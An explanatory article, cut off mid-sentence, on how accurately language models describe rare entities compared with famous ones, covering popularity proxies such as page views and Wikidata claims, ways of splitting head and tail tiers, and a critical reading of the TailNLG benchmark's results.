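# How reliably language models describe rare entities compared with well-known ones

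## What a rare entity is and what describing one involves

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and write text in response to requests. People ask them to describe named things, such as a politician, a river, a company or a novel, which researchers call entities. Models describe famous entities more accurately than obscure ones, but readers can easily miss the difference because the descriptions of obscure ones often read just as smoothly.

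In *TailNLG*, Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark (a fixed set of test items) from Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia. One of their examples is London, which they class as a head entity, one of the few about which Wikidata holds a great many statements. Another is Doğan Güzel, a Turkish cartoonist who drew the comic strip *Qirix*. He is a long-tail entity, one of the very many with few statements. The terms come from the shape of a graph that plots the number of statements per entity, ordered from most to fewest. The curve has a narrow, tall head on the left and a long, low tail on the right.

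An entity is the thing a name refers to, so counting its mentions takes more than searching for its name. "Buffalo" can mean a city in New York State or its football team, and an article on the team's quarterback may call the team "the Bills" or just "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) used software to identify which entity each such phrase refers to across all of English Wikipedia. They found about 400 million mentions of 7.3 million entities.

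### Why a few entities get most of the mentions

Those mentions are spread very unevenly across entities. Wikipedia's editors usually link only the first mention of an entity in an article, so the number of links to an entity is a reasonable estimate of how many articles mention it. The following are Gottesman and colleagues' counts for the roughly 4.3 million entities with at least one link, along with shares calculated from those counts.

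| Links received | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 993,000 | 23% |
| 2 to 10 | 2.2 million | 51% |
| 11 to 100 | 967,000 | 22% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 141,000 | 3% |
| more than 1,000 | 13,000 | 0.3% |

The entities average about 27 links each, but three quarters of them have ten or fewer. A small group with far more links pulls the average up.

Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, which linguists have long known. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) describes the law as holding in almost all languages. Entity counts follow it more loosely, in that a few are very large and most are very small. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning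 Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted country names in the text used to train OLMo-2, a family of models whose training data is public. China appears 441 million times, about 65 times as often as Luxembourg, a fairly well-known country that appears 6.8 million times.

Some entities are rare partly because few writers have a reason to mention them. People writing about finance, football, weather, theatre and war all have reasons to mention London, while few people writing about anything other than cartooning or the Turkish and Kurdish press have a reason to mention Güzel. Rarity also depends partly on who writes. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that people in the United States and other developed countries write a disproportionate share of training text. Rarity in this sense is a property of the texts and does not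 measure importance. Güzel is a long-tail entity even though a 2016 photograph of him in police custody became a symbol for people protesting against Turkey's treatment of journalists. Rarity also varies with the texts counted. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.29 between an entity's frequency in Wikidata and its frequency in one large training collection.

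### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers first pretrain the model by having it predict each token of an enormous body of text in turn. After a poor prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. Large models have anywhere from under a billion to trillions of parameters.

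A language model picks up facts during training because they help it predict text, not because anyone enters them one by one. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A model that associates the book with Virginia Woolf will predict the rest of the sentence better than one that does not. Parametric knowledge is the usual term for what a model can state from its trained parameters without looking anything up.

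*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, explains that the expected adjustment a fact produces during training is proportional to how often the fact appears. A common fact produces repeated adjustments that reinforce one another. Later training on other material can overwrite the few adjustments that a rare fact produces.

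Chan and colleagues tested the effect of frequency directly, though on a narrower task than description. They trained small models from scratch and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is the larger country. Brazil is about fifteen times larger, but France has about three times as many mentions in the training text. Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever country appeared more often in the text. This shortcut is reasonable, since larger countries generally get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales). When the researchers rebalanced the text so that countries appeared about equally often, the early preference became much weaker, which is good evidence that the uneven counts had caused it. With ordinary, unbalanced text, the preference faded as training went on but never quite disappeared. Even late in training, the models did better on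 pairs where the right answer was also the more frequent name. The small models needed some added practice sentences to learn the task. OLMo-2 models, trained on natural text alone, went through the same phases in the same order, although not every phase appeared for every task and model size.

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not the same as answering a request. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is a reasonable continuation of the text. Developers address this problem with instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. Most people use instruction-tuned models, which are much better at doing what a user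 asks but can still give factually wrong answers.

Developers then usually train the model on pairs of responses to the same request, one marked as better, so that responses like the better one become more probable. The effect for rare entities is not obvious. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the request is to explain malaria, the preferred response is an explanation, and the rejected response is an admission of not knowing what malaria is. That preference is surely right for malaria, but it would be a bad habit to carry over to an unknown cartoonist. Badhe and colleagues also describe this kind of training as having the opposite effect, leading models to hedge or abstain (reply that they do not know) on obscure questions.

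A model that has little information about an entity and does not abstain may hallucinate, that is, produce a plausible but false statement. It generates text by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next token and adding a selected token to the text, until a special end token is selected. No step in this process checks the text against the facts. Badhe and colleagues point out that pretraining rewards a model for predicting text well, and that when a fact is rare, a common, generic continuation can be the better prediction. In their example, a model may describe a person born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant because most people there were peasants. This is a sensible guess about an unknown French person, but it may well be wrong about a particular one.

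### Wording supplied facts and writing from memory

"Describe this entity" can mean two quite different jobs, and researchers have tested both.

In one kind of task, the model receives the facts and only has to put them into sentences. Each fact usually comes as a triple, in the form subject, relation, object, for example *Jet Li, place of birth, Beijing*. Researchers call turning triples into prose "verbalisation". A test item often joins several triples. One of Draetta and colleagues' items gives Paul S. Newman as the creator of the comics character Solar, Manhattan as Newman's birthplace, and the Inkpot Award as an award he received. A good text has to make clear that Newman, not Solar, was born in Manhattan.

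The standard here is faithfulness to the input. Draetta and colleagues instructed the models to write solely from the triples, and the volunteers who checked the human-written reference texts had to ask whether each one contained "all and only the information from the data". Suppose the input holds two triples, one giving Güzel's occupation as cartoonist and one giving *Qirix* as his notable work. There are several ways to go wrong:

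- a text that never mentions *Qirix* has an omission;
- a text that calls him an award-winning cartoonist has an addition;
- a text that makes him the publisher of *Qirix* has the wrong relation;
- a text with a wrong verb form or a wrong gender has a grammatical error, even if every fact is in place.

The addition in this example is true, since Güzel won an award for courage in editorial cartooning in 1999. It is still an error because the input does not mention it.

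Mistakes in practice are often less clear-cut. Draetta and colleagues quote an Italian output about Karl Marx, generated from triples that gave his wife's name and listed his citizenship as "statelessness". The model wrote that Marx had been apathetic towards citizenship and had preferred to be stateless, which turns a legal status into an attitude. Marx is one of the best-known philosophers, so models can make unwanted additions even when an entity is well known. Another Italian output has the facts right about a woman called Amanda Ammann but makes a grammatical error, describing her as a Swiss citizen in the feminine and a model in the masculine.

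In the other job, the model receives a name and a request and has to supply the facts from memory. False statements are the most important errors here. To find them, a checker needs an outside source on the entity, which may be limited or missing for rare entities. Omissions matter much less because there is no fixed list of facts to cover. A description of Güzel that consists of two accurate sentences is short but still accurate. If the model abstains, the reader gets no description but is not misled.

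The two standards can disagree about the same sentence. The remark about Güzel's award is an error when a model is wording supplied facts but correct when it is writing from memory. Conversely, one of the English reference texts in Draetta and colleagues' benchmark gives Turkey as the birthplace of the Athenian statesman Themistocles, presumably because the triple does. He was born in Attica and died in what is now Turkey. A model that reproduced that sentence from the triple would be doing its task correctly but misinforming the reader.

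A result on one job therefore cannot be used as a result on the other. A person who had never heard of Güzel could turn two triples about him into a good sentence, and a model with no parametric knowledge of him may be able to do the same. Good verbalisation is evidence of how well a model handles language and its input, but it is very weak evidence that the model could have supplied the facts unaided.

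### Perplexity

Researchers also measure how unexpected a piece of text is to a model, whether or not the text is true. The usual measure is perplexity. The model gives each token a probability, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities. If a name has two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the negative logarithms are both 0.693, their average is 0.693, and the exponential of that average, the perplexity, is 2. The model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.02 instead, the negative logarithms are 2.303 and 3.912, their average is 3.107, and the perplexity is about 22. Higher perplexity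 means the text is less predictable to the model.

Rare names tend to have high perplexity. Draetta and colleagues computed the perplexity of the bare names in their benchmark for six models, and the long-tail names had higher values than the head names. Perplexity also depends on a name's spelling and language, not only its fame. The software that divides text into tokens keeps common English words whole, but Badhe and colleagues note that it tends to break rare names into several fragments. Different models also divide names differently, so a name with a perplexity of 22 in one model and 30 in another is not necessarily more unusual for the second model.

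A model that has just received Güzel's name in a triple can copy it, and will normally give the name a much higher probability than it would without the triple.

A name on its own asserts nothing, so it cannot be false, however unexpected it is. Even a whole sentence can have high perplexity and still be true. Doğan Güzel is a cartoonist, but a model that has rarely encountered his name may assign quite a low probability to a sentence saying so. The same model might assign a higher probability to a sentence calling him a footballer, because so much more text is about footballers.

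## How benchmarks separate well-known from rare entities

To separate well-known entities from rare ones, researchers rank them by a popularity proxy, a measurable stand-in for how well known an entity is, and choose where to divide the ranking. The choice of proxy and the choice of cutoff both affect which entities count as rare, so the "tail entities" in two benchmarks can have little in common.

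### Popularity proxies

*The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) compares ten datasets for testing what models know, including the paper's own RiDiC, which covers 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. RiDiC, FActScore, WildHallucinations and LongFact require open-ended descriptions. EntityQuestions, PopQA, Head-to-Tail, WiTQA, LTGen and the pair TriviaQA and Natural Questions consist of short-answer questions.

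| Dataset | Task | Popularity proxy | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | short answers | Wikipedia links | 24,000 |
| PopQA | short answers | Wikipedia page views | 14,000 |
| FActScore | descriptions | page views and text frequency | 183 |
| TriviaQA and Natural Questions | short answers | counts in training text | over 100,000 |
| Head-to-Tail | short answers | votes, ratings, citations, works or facts | 18,000 |
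| WildHallucinations | descriptions | perplexity of the name | 8,000 |
| WiTQA | short answers | Wikidata triples | 14,000 |
| LongFact | descriptions | none | 2,200 |
| LTGen | short answers | Wikipedia page views | 19,000 |
| RiDiC | descriptions | Wikipedia page views | 3,000 |

The entry for Head-to-Tail follows the paper itself (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which does not mention page views. Researchers measured popularity in EntityQuestions, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WildHallucinations only after the datasets were built, so these datasets may not contain many rare entities.

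Page views, the most common choice, count how often people open an entity's Wikipedia article. They are free and public, but they measure how much people read about an entity rather than how much is written about it, and models are trained on what is written. Page views also depend on when they are counted. Braslavski and colleagues used views from 2024, and their head entities include the Xiaomi SU7, a car that went on sale that year, and Hurricane Beryl, which struck that summer. Their tail includes the 1977 Vrancea earthquake, which killed more than 1,500 people. Older training text would contain little or nothing about the car or the hurricane.

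Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by counting views only up to the date when their models' training text ends. They mention Greenland as a place that may have become much more popular since. Sun and colleagues left out most recent films, books and academic articles for a similar reason. They ranked films by the number of IMDb votes, good or bad, and articles by citations. For entities with no such figures, they counted facts in a database or, for scholars, published works.

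Incoming links reflect what people write, which is closer to what a model trains on, but they favour entities that help to describe other entities. A country, for example, gets links from articles about its towns, politicians and rivers. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) uses a related measure, the number of facts that have a given entity as their object, in a graph of about 100,000 entities. The paper acknowledges that this measures the entity's popularity, not how often the whole fact appears. France may be the object of thousands of facts, including some that appear only once in a model's training data.

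The number of Wikidata claims (statements) is easy to look up, even for entities with no Wikipedia article, but it depends heavily on how the data was added. Wikidata lists 426,449 rivers, but fewer than a tenth have an English Wikipedia page. Braslavski and colleagues assume that someone imported the rest in bulk from an outside database. An import like that can give a river several claims even if no one has written a sentence about it. This may be one reason Wikidata matched training text so poorly in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't*.

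The number of times an entity is mentioned in the training text is the most direct measure of a model's exposure to it, but most developers do not publish that text. Even when they do, counting takes a lot of work. Mozafari and colleagues needed 16 machines for a week to index the 7.4 trillion tokens behind two OLMo models. They also used another language model to filter out ambiguous names such as "us", a very common English word that Wikidata lists as an alternative name for the United States.

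A search that leaves out an entity's alternative names misses some of its mentions. For example, a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses "the Bills" and "the team". Gottesman and colleagues measured what share of the passages found by name searches mentioned the intended entity. The share fell as low as 27% as they retrieved more passages, but stayed above 97% when they searched by entity instead of by name.

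The perplexity of an entity's name requires no outside data at all, only access to the model's probabilities. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measures a model's familiarity with an entity by the average log-probability of the tokens in its name. This gives the same ranking as perplexity, with the most familiar names having the lowest perplexity. Across 22 models, the rank correlation between familiarity and page views averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.)

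That is a good match for a measure that uses only the name, but the measure can fail when a name consists of ordinary words. An obscure stream called the White River, for example, has quite a predictable name. The measure is also somewhat circular, because if entities are classed as rare based on a model's own uncertainty, it is less surprising that the model does worse on them. Draetta and colleagues reduced this risk by sorting entities by claims first and using name perplexity only to check the result.

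### How far the proxies disagree

Within English Wikipedia, several proxies for how well known an entity is agree fairly well. For rivers, Braslavski and colleagues found correlations above 0.7 among page views, incoming links and edit counts. Agreement across languages is weaker. English and Chinese page views correlate at 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for cars, but only 0.16 for disasters, perhaps because people mostly look up disasters that affected places they know.

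The figure for disasters is a problem for RiDiC itself, because its tiers are based on English page views even when the models write in Chinese. A disaster in the tail could be familiar to many Chinese readers and appear often in Chinese text, so the difference between head and tail disasters in the Chinese results is weak evidence about how fame among Chinese speakers affects accuracy.

Mozafari and colleagues compared page views with mention counts in the training text for people, places, organisations, works of art and products. They sampled 5,000 entities of each type from Wikidata, then kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. The rank correlation, averaged over the five types, was 0.76 for all the selected entities, 0.41 among the frequent ones and 0.10 among the rare ones. For rare people and rare places it was close to zero.

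Some of this contrast comes from the sampling. Including only the two extremes tends to raise a correlation, while looking within a narrow range tends to lower it. Even so, 0.10 is very low. Page views can separate London from Doğan Güzel, but they are a poor way to tell whether Güzel is better known than another obscure cartoonist.

### Where to cut the ranking

Draetta and colleagues used a Pareto cut-off, named after the rule of thumb that 20% of items account for 80% of the total. They took 20,000 entities in each category, such as artists, and found the minimum number of claims an entity needed to be in the top fifth. Entities with fewer claims were candidates for the long tail. From these, they selected entities with a Wikipedia page in only one of English, Italian and Spanish.

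Sun and colleagues divided the total popularity into thirds instead. They sorted the entities of one type from most to least popular and calculated a running total down the list, including the current entity each time. The rule has three parts:

- an entity is head if the running total is at most one third of the overall total;
- it is torso if the running total is between one third and two thirds;
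- it is tail if the running total is above two thirds.

Their example has twelve entities with scores of 8, 4, 2, 2 and then eight scores of 1, which add up to 24. The first entity is the head, the next three are the torso and the last eight are the tail, so each tier has a total score of 8. Braslavski and colleagues also gave each tier a third of the total page views.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of a sample of Wikipedia pages. This gives a clear contrast, but it leaves out the middle 60%, so it cannot show where in the ranking accuracy starts to drop. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) compares the top and bottom quarters. If accuracy falls steadily as popularity falls, the same model will show a larger gap between fifths than between quarters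 because the groups are further apart.

Another approach is to group items into ranges by how often they appear in the training text. Gottesman and colleagues did this for questions, counting the passages that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. This count is closer to the frequency of a fact than to the fame of an entity. For example, a company could appear in 500 passages, only two of which also mention the town where its founder was born.

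Suppose a category has ten entities with 500, 300, 60, 40, 30, 25, 20, 10, 10 and 5 mentions, or 1,000 in all. The table applies each rule to these counts. The bins are powers of ten, chosen for illustration, and are based on mentions of the entity alone.

| Mentions | Pareto cut-off | Thirds | Fifths | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | head | head | top | 100 to 999 |
| 300 | head | torso | top | 100 to 999 |
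| 60, 40, 30, 25, 20 | below cut-off | tail | left out | 10 to 99 |
| 10, 10 | below cut-off | tail | one bottom, one left out | 10 to 99 |
| 5 | below cut-off | tail | bottom | 1 to 9 |

The entity with 300 mentions is head under the Pareto rule because the first two entities make up 20% of the category and have 80% of the mentions. It is torso under the thirds rule because the table places an entity that crosses a boundary in the tier where its range of mentions begins. The first entity covers the range from 0 to 50% of all mentions, so it is head. The second covers 50% to 80%, so it is torso.

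Taken literally, Sun and colleagues' rule would leave the head empty, because the first entity alone brings the running total to 50%. That entity, with 500 mentions, would be torso, and the one with 300 would be tail. This matters much less in a large category where no single entity has a big share of the mentions.

The fifths rule puts two entities in the bottom fifth, but two entities are tied at 10 mentions and there is room for only one of them. Someone has to break the tie arbitrarily or change the size of the group.

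Adding an eleventh entity with 5,000 mentions also affects each rule's classification differently. Under the thirds rule, with the same convention, the entity with 500 mentions drops from head to tail because five sixths of the mentions now come before it, but its bin stays the same. The Pareto rule becomes ambiguous because a fifth of eleven entities is about two, but the new entity alone has more than 80% of the mentions.

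Popularity within real categories can also be very uneven. Braslavski and colleagues found that 81 rivers, or 0.2% of those with an English Wikipedia page, draw a third of all river page views. Among cars, 267 models, or 3.6%, draw the same share. Sun and colleagues ranked about 7.5 million films and other titles by IMDb votes, placing 767 in the head and 4,113 in the torso. The title ranked 4,881st is therefore a tail entity, although plenty of people have presumably seen it. If they had put the top fifth of titles in the head, it would have held about 1.5 million.

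The size of the tiers also depends on the proxy. When Sun and colleagues ranked entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, by number of facts, about 17% were head or torso. When they ranked IMDb titles by votes, less than 0.1% were.

The same tier can also mean different things in different categories. According to Braslavski and colleagues' totals for 2024, the average river page had about 1,500 views and the average car page about 47,500, so a car in the tail tier may be less obscure than a river in the tail tier. *Beyond Questions* (2026) instead ranks a random sample of entities in a single list by number of Wikidata statements. It divides the list into three groups, each much larger than the next more popular one, so its "low popularity" group is not equivalent to a tail tier defined within a category.

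### Entities too rare to test

Checking a description requires a source with enough information. Braslavski and colleagues found that Wikipedia pages on rare entities often have only a sentence or two, so they excluded very short pages and stubs (articles that Wikipedia's editors have marked as too short and incomplete). The counts below show how many entities remained after each step, before sampling.

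| Entities | Rivers | Disasters | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Wikidata | 426,449 | 6,948 | 12,917 |
| With an English Wikipedia page | 40,914 | 3,706 | 7,347 |
| With a page that is not a stub | 17,783 | 3,413 | 6,445 |

After filtering, about half of the disasters and cars in Wikidata remain, but only 4% of the rivers. Most of the rivers are removed at an earlier step because they have no page. Braslavski and colleagues describe the bias from excluding stubs and short pages as modest, which seems fair for disasters and cars, but more than half of the river pages are stubs.

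TailNLG has similar limits. Its long-tail entities must have a Wikipedia page, and Draetta and colleagues kept only sets of triples available in English, Italian and Spanish. Calderon and colleagues started from Wikipedia pages and note that the facts there are relatively prominent. In all three benchmarks, "rare" means rare among reasonably well-documented entities. They leave out a local company with no encyclopedia article, though its owner or customers may well ask a model about it. If accuracy keeps falling for entities rarer than those tested, the benchmark results understate the difference between famous entities and the rarest ones.

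### Shared names

Rare entities can also be harder to identify by name. Braslavski and colleagues found that shared names become more common as entities get less popular. In September 2025, English Wikipedia had eight Colorado Rivers, distinguished by notes in brackets, such as "Colorado River (Argentina)". Ignoring these notes, the researchers counted 3,293 non-unique names among rivers with an English page, compared with 194 among disasters and 169 among cars.

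Shared names can make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a researcher asks for a description of the Colorado River, meaning the one in Argentina, and the model accurately describes the one that runs through the Grand Canyon. A checker using the article on the Argentine river will mark most of the statements as false, even though nothing in the request indicated the lesser-known river. Shared names also distort the proxies. A simple search of the training text would count all mentions of the American river as mentions of the Argentine one, and could place the Argentine river in the head.

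Adding a detail to the request helps, but not always. Sun and colleagues included publication years to distinguish books with similar titles. When they asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it named Chuck Palahniuk, whose much better-known novel *Choke* came out in 2001. The right answer was Stuart Woods, and the model was at fault because the year ruled out Palahniuk's book.

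Calderon and colleagues were stricter and discarded any fact whose question had more than one possible answer. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it removes a difficulty people face when they ask about rare entities.

### Region, language and gender

Rare entities differ from well-known ones in more than popularity. Badhe and colleagues treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as "long-tail", and describe how it overlaps with language, culture, specialist subjects and time. If most of the rare entities in a test come from one region, a researcher cannot easily tell whether a model performs poorly on them because they are rare or because it performs poorly on that region.

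Braslavski and colleagues tried to sample evenly from Africa, the Americas, Europe, and a combined region of Asia, Australia and Oceania. They came close for rivers, with 217 to 266 from each region, but could not do the same for cars or disasters. Among entities with an English Wikipedia page, Wikidata places only 88 disasters and four cars in Africa. The final dataset has 18 African disasters and no African cars. Another 301 disasters in the dataset have no recorded region, mostly because hurricanes form at sea and cross large areas. Similar regional totals for rivers do not guarantee the same mix of regions in the head and the tail, particularly since the researchers included every head river.

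TailNLG defines rarity partly by language, so an artist with a page only in Italian can qualify as long-tail while being familiar to many Italians. If a model describes that artist badly in English, the cause may be a lack of English text about them, even if there is a fair amount in Italian. Name perplexity has a similar problem because spelling affects it, which can make someone famous in another country look rare.

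Gender is harder to assess because none of the proxies accounts for it. Draetta and colleagues note that women and non-Western people are under-represented among Wikidata's contributors, which affects which entities the database covers well. They chose a purely statistical definition to avoid adding further assumptions, but acknowledge that it may overlook cultural factors. If women make up a larger share of the people in the tail than in the head, and a model describes women less accurately for some other reason, the errors will appear to be caused by rarity.

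Researchers can control for some of these differences. Sun and colleagues used each question template equally often for head, torso and tail entities, so the lower accuracy they found for tail entities cannot be due to a harder mix of questions. The same approach would work for gender or region if a benchmark had enough entities in every group, but the counts for African cars show that some groups can have too few.

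## Tests in which the model is given the facts

TailNLG is the benchmark that most directly tests whether models have more trouble putting supplied facts into words when the entity is rare. Draetta and colleagues' results on it are mixed, although they conclude that models show a "consistent bias" against long-tail entities. Other researchers have given models facts about obscure or invented entities and mostly found that an unfamiliar name makes only a small difference.

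### How TailNLG works

The benchmark covers 18 categories, including politicians, airports, foods, rivers and astronauts. It has 615 sets of triples, each in English, Italian and Spanish. About two thirds of the sets concern long-tail entities (those below the Pareto cut-off). Each set has a reference text in each language, which shows one good way to put the triples into words.

Volunteers wrote 616 of the reference texts, 344 of them in Italian. DeepL translated each one into the other two languages, and two more models marked likely errors and corrected them. Volunteers then checked 50 of the lower-rated translations in each of the six directions and suggested corrections. The table in Draetta and colleagues' paper lists 725 human-quality references and 1,120 machine-translated ones. The paper's text reverses these totals, but the table must be right, because 616 original texts and at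 most 300 corrected translations cannot add up to 1,120. In English, only 168 of the 615 references are of human quality.

The researchers tested six instruction-tuned models: Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen with 3 and 7 billion, and Gemma with 4 and 12 billion. All six are small compared with the leading models of 2026. The prompt contained instructions and the triples but no worked examples. Each model wrote three texts for every set of triples, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.

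### Scoring a text by its resemblance to a reference

Software then compared each output with the reference text. Some of the scores it computed measure how many words or letters the two texts share. Suppose the reference is "Güzel is a Turkish cartoonist". One model writes "Güzel works as a cartoonist from Turkey", which is accurate, and another writes "Güzel is a Turkish footballer", which is false. A score called ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts:

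- the accurate sentence shares three words with the reference ("Güzel", "a" and "cartoonist"), so its score is 2 × 3 / 12 = 0.5;
- the false sentence shares four ("Güzel", "is", "a" and "Turkish"), so its score is 2 × 4 / 10 = 0.8.

ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words instead, and it gives the accurate sentence 0 and the false one 0.75. BLEU, another common score, counts shared sequences of up to four words, while chrF++ mainly counts shared strings of letters.

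BERTScore is meant to compare meanings. It uses a separate language model to turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. It then matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. "Turkish" and "Turkey" have similar embeddings, so BERTScore gives the accurate sentence more credit than ROUGE does. But "cartoonist" and "footballer" are both occupations and appear in similar sentences, so the false sentence's score may drop very little. Draetta and colleagues rescaled the scores so that unrelated texts get about 0 and identical texts get 1.

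All of these scores can miss a factual error, and all of them can penalise a faithful text for using different words.

### What Draetta and colleagues found

The table gives results for the larger model in each family, with long-tail entities before the slash and head entities after it. The perplexity figures are averages over the three languages.

| Model | BERTScore, English | ROUGE-1, Italian | Perplexity |
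|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.49 / 0.46 | 135 / 74 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.59 | 456 / 797 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.45 | 139 / 88 |

The best evidence for a bias is the English BERTScore, which is 0.03 or 0.04 higher for head entities in all three models, a statistically significant difference in each. In Spanish the gap is 0.01 or 0.02, and only Gemma's is significant. In Italian, Llama-8B scores higher on long-tail entities (0.46 against 0.45) and Gemma-12B scores 0.61 on both, although the paper states that BERTScore is higher for head entities "in all cases". When the three languages were combined, all six models scored higher on head entities, but by no more than 0.03, and the researchers marked none of these differences as significant.

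By contrast, word-overlap scores are higher for long-tail entities wherever the difference is significant, most clearly in Italian. Draetta and colleagues suggest that models add more material of their own when they write about well-known entities, which makes the output less like the reference. Their example is the Italian text in which a model turned Karl Marx's statelessness into apathy towards citizenship. If they are right, models are less faithful to the triples when the entity is famous, which is nearly the opposite of the bias they describe. However, one example is not enough to establish this, and nobody counted the additions.

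Perplexity is higher for long-tail entities than for head entities in five of the six models, and much lower in Gemma-12B. The paper's results section describes the Gemma models' perplexity as always lower for long-tail entities, but its discussion section describes it as higher. Neither description fits both models, since Gemma-4B averages 4,725 for long-tail entities and 3,488 for head entities. Averages that large probably reflect a few extreme outputs, so medians would have been more informative.

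Even where the pattern is clear, it does not show that the task was harder for the models. A text about Doğan Güzel contains that name, which raises the text's perplexity however well it is written. Most of this effect should disappear if the model can copy the name from the triples during scoring. But the high values suggest that the models scored the finished texts without the triples, because a model would normally give a single-digit perplexity to text it had just generated with the names in its input.

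Language made a much bigger difference than rarity. Llama-8B's average BERTScore was 0.63 in English and 0.45 in Italian, a gap of 0.18, compared with 0.02 between head and long-tail entities. Scores in different languages are not strictly comparable, but Draetta and colleagues also noticed more additions and omissions in the Italian outputs. Italian requires a choice of gender that English does not, which is a problem in the text that uses a feminine word for Amanda Ammann's citizenship and a masculine one for her work as a model. Her triples give only her citizenship and occupation. Her first name strongly suggests that she is a woman, but some names give no clue, and a language model writing in Italian about an obscure person with such a name may have to guess, even though it has all the facts that the task supplies.

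### Other explanations for the gap

The BERTScore gap depends heavily on who or what wrote the reference texts. The scores below combine the three languages and again list long-tail entities first.

| Model | Human-quality references | Machine-translated references |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.47 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.53 |
| Llama-8B | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| Gemma-4B | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.58 |
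| Gemma-12B | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.63 / 0.65 |
| Qwen-3B | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.52 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.62 |

With machine-translated references, head entities score 0.03 higher on average. With human-quality references, the average difference is about 0.005, which is next to nothing.

One possible reason is that translation software makes more mistakes with rare names, as Draetta and colleagues suggest. They show a case where the correction model changed the name of the Italian comic *Lupo Alberto* to "Wolfy Albert", a mistranslation under their own guidelines. A model that correctly wrote "Lupo Alberto" would lose points if the reference contained that error. Another possible reason is that more than half of the human-quality references are in Italian, where the gap was small anyway. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but both make it less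 likely that the gap comes from how models handle rare entities.

The facts also differ between the two groups, because Draetta and colleagues did not match the relations in the head and long-tail triples. Sun and colleagues did match relations, through their question templates. An entity with few claims in Wikidata may have mostly simple ones, such as an occupation and a place of birth, which could make long-tail sets easier to put into words and hide a real disadvantage. Other differences in content could create a disadvantage unrelated to rarity.

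Draetta and colleagues also compared their long-tail sets with WebNLG, the standard benchmark for turning triples into text, which dates from 2017 and pairs DBpedia triples with texts that people wrote from them. All three larger models had significantly higher ROUGE scores and lower perplexity on WebNLG, which the researchers take as further evidence that models do better on well-known entities. The BERTScore results were less clear, since only Gemma-12B scored significantly higher on WebNLG and Llama-8B scored slightly lower.

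In TailNLG, the head entities show no sign of scoring closer to WebNLG on ROUGE-1 than the long-tail entities do. They should score closer if the models did better on WebNLG because its entities are better known.

| Model | TailNLG, long-tail | TailNLG, head | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The models score no better on London and Google than on obscure entities here, so most of the difference must come from something else about WebNLG. Its texts have been online for years, and the models may well have trained on them. Its relations and writing style also differ.

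TailNLG therefore offers some evidence that models describe rare entities slightly worse than well-known ones in English, as measured by similarity to references that are mostly machine translations. It did not count factual errors, so it offers no evidence about them.

### Swapping the names

A cleaner way to test the effect of familiarity is to keep the structure of the facts and change the names. Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, made three versions of each set of triples: a factual version, a counterfactual version that replaced each entity with a random one of the same type, such as one city with another, and a fictional version with names that GPT-3 had invented. Random replacement can produce impossible facts, and one counterfactual set describes a person born in 1975 who took part in a sporting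 event in 1970.

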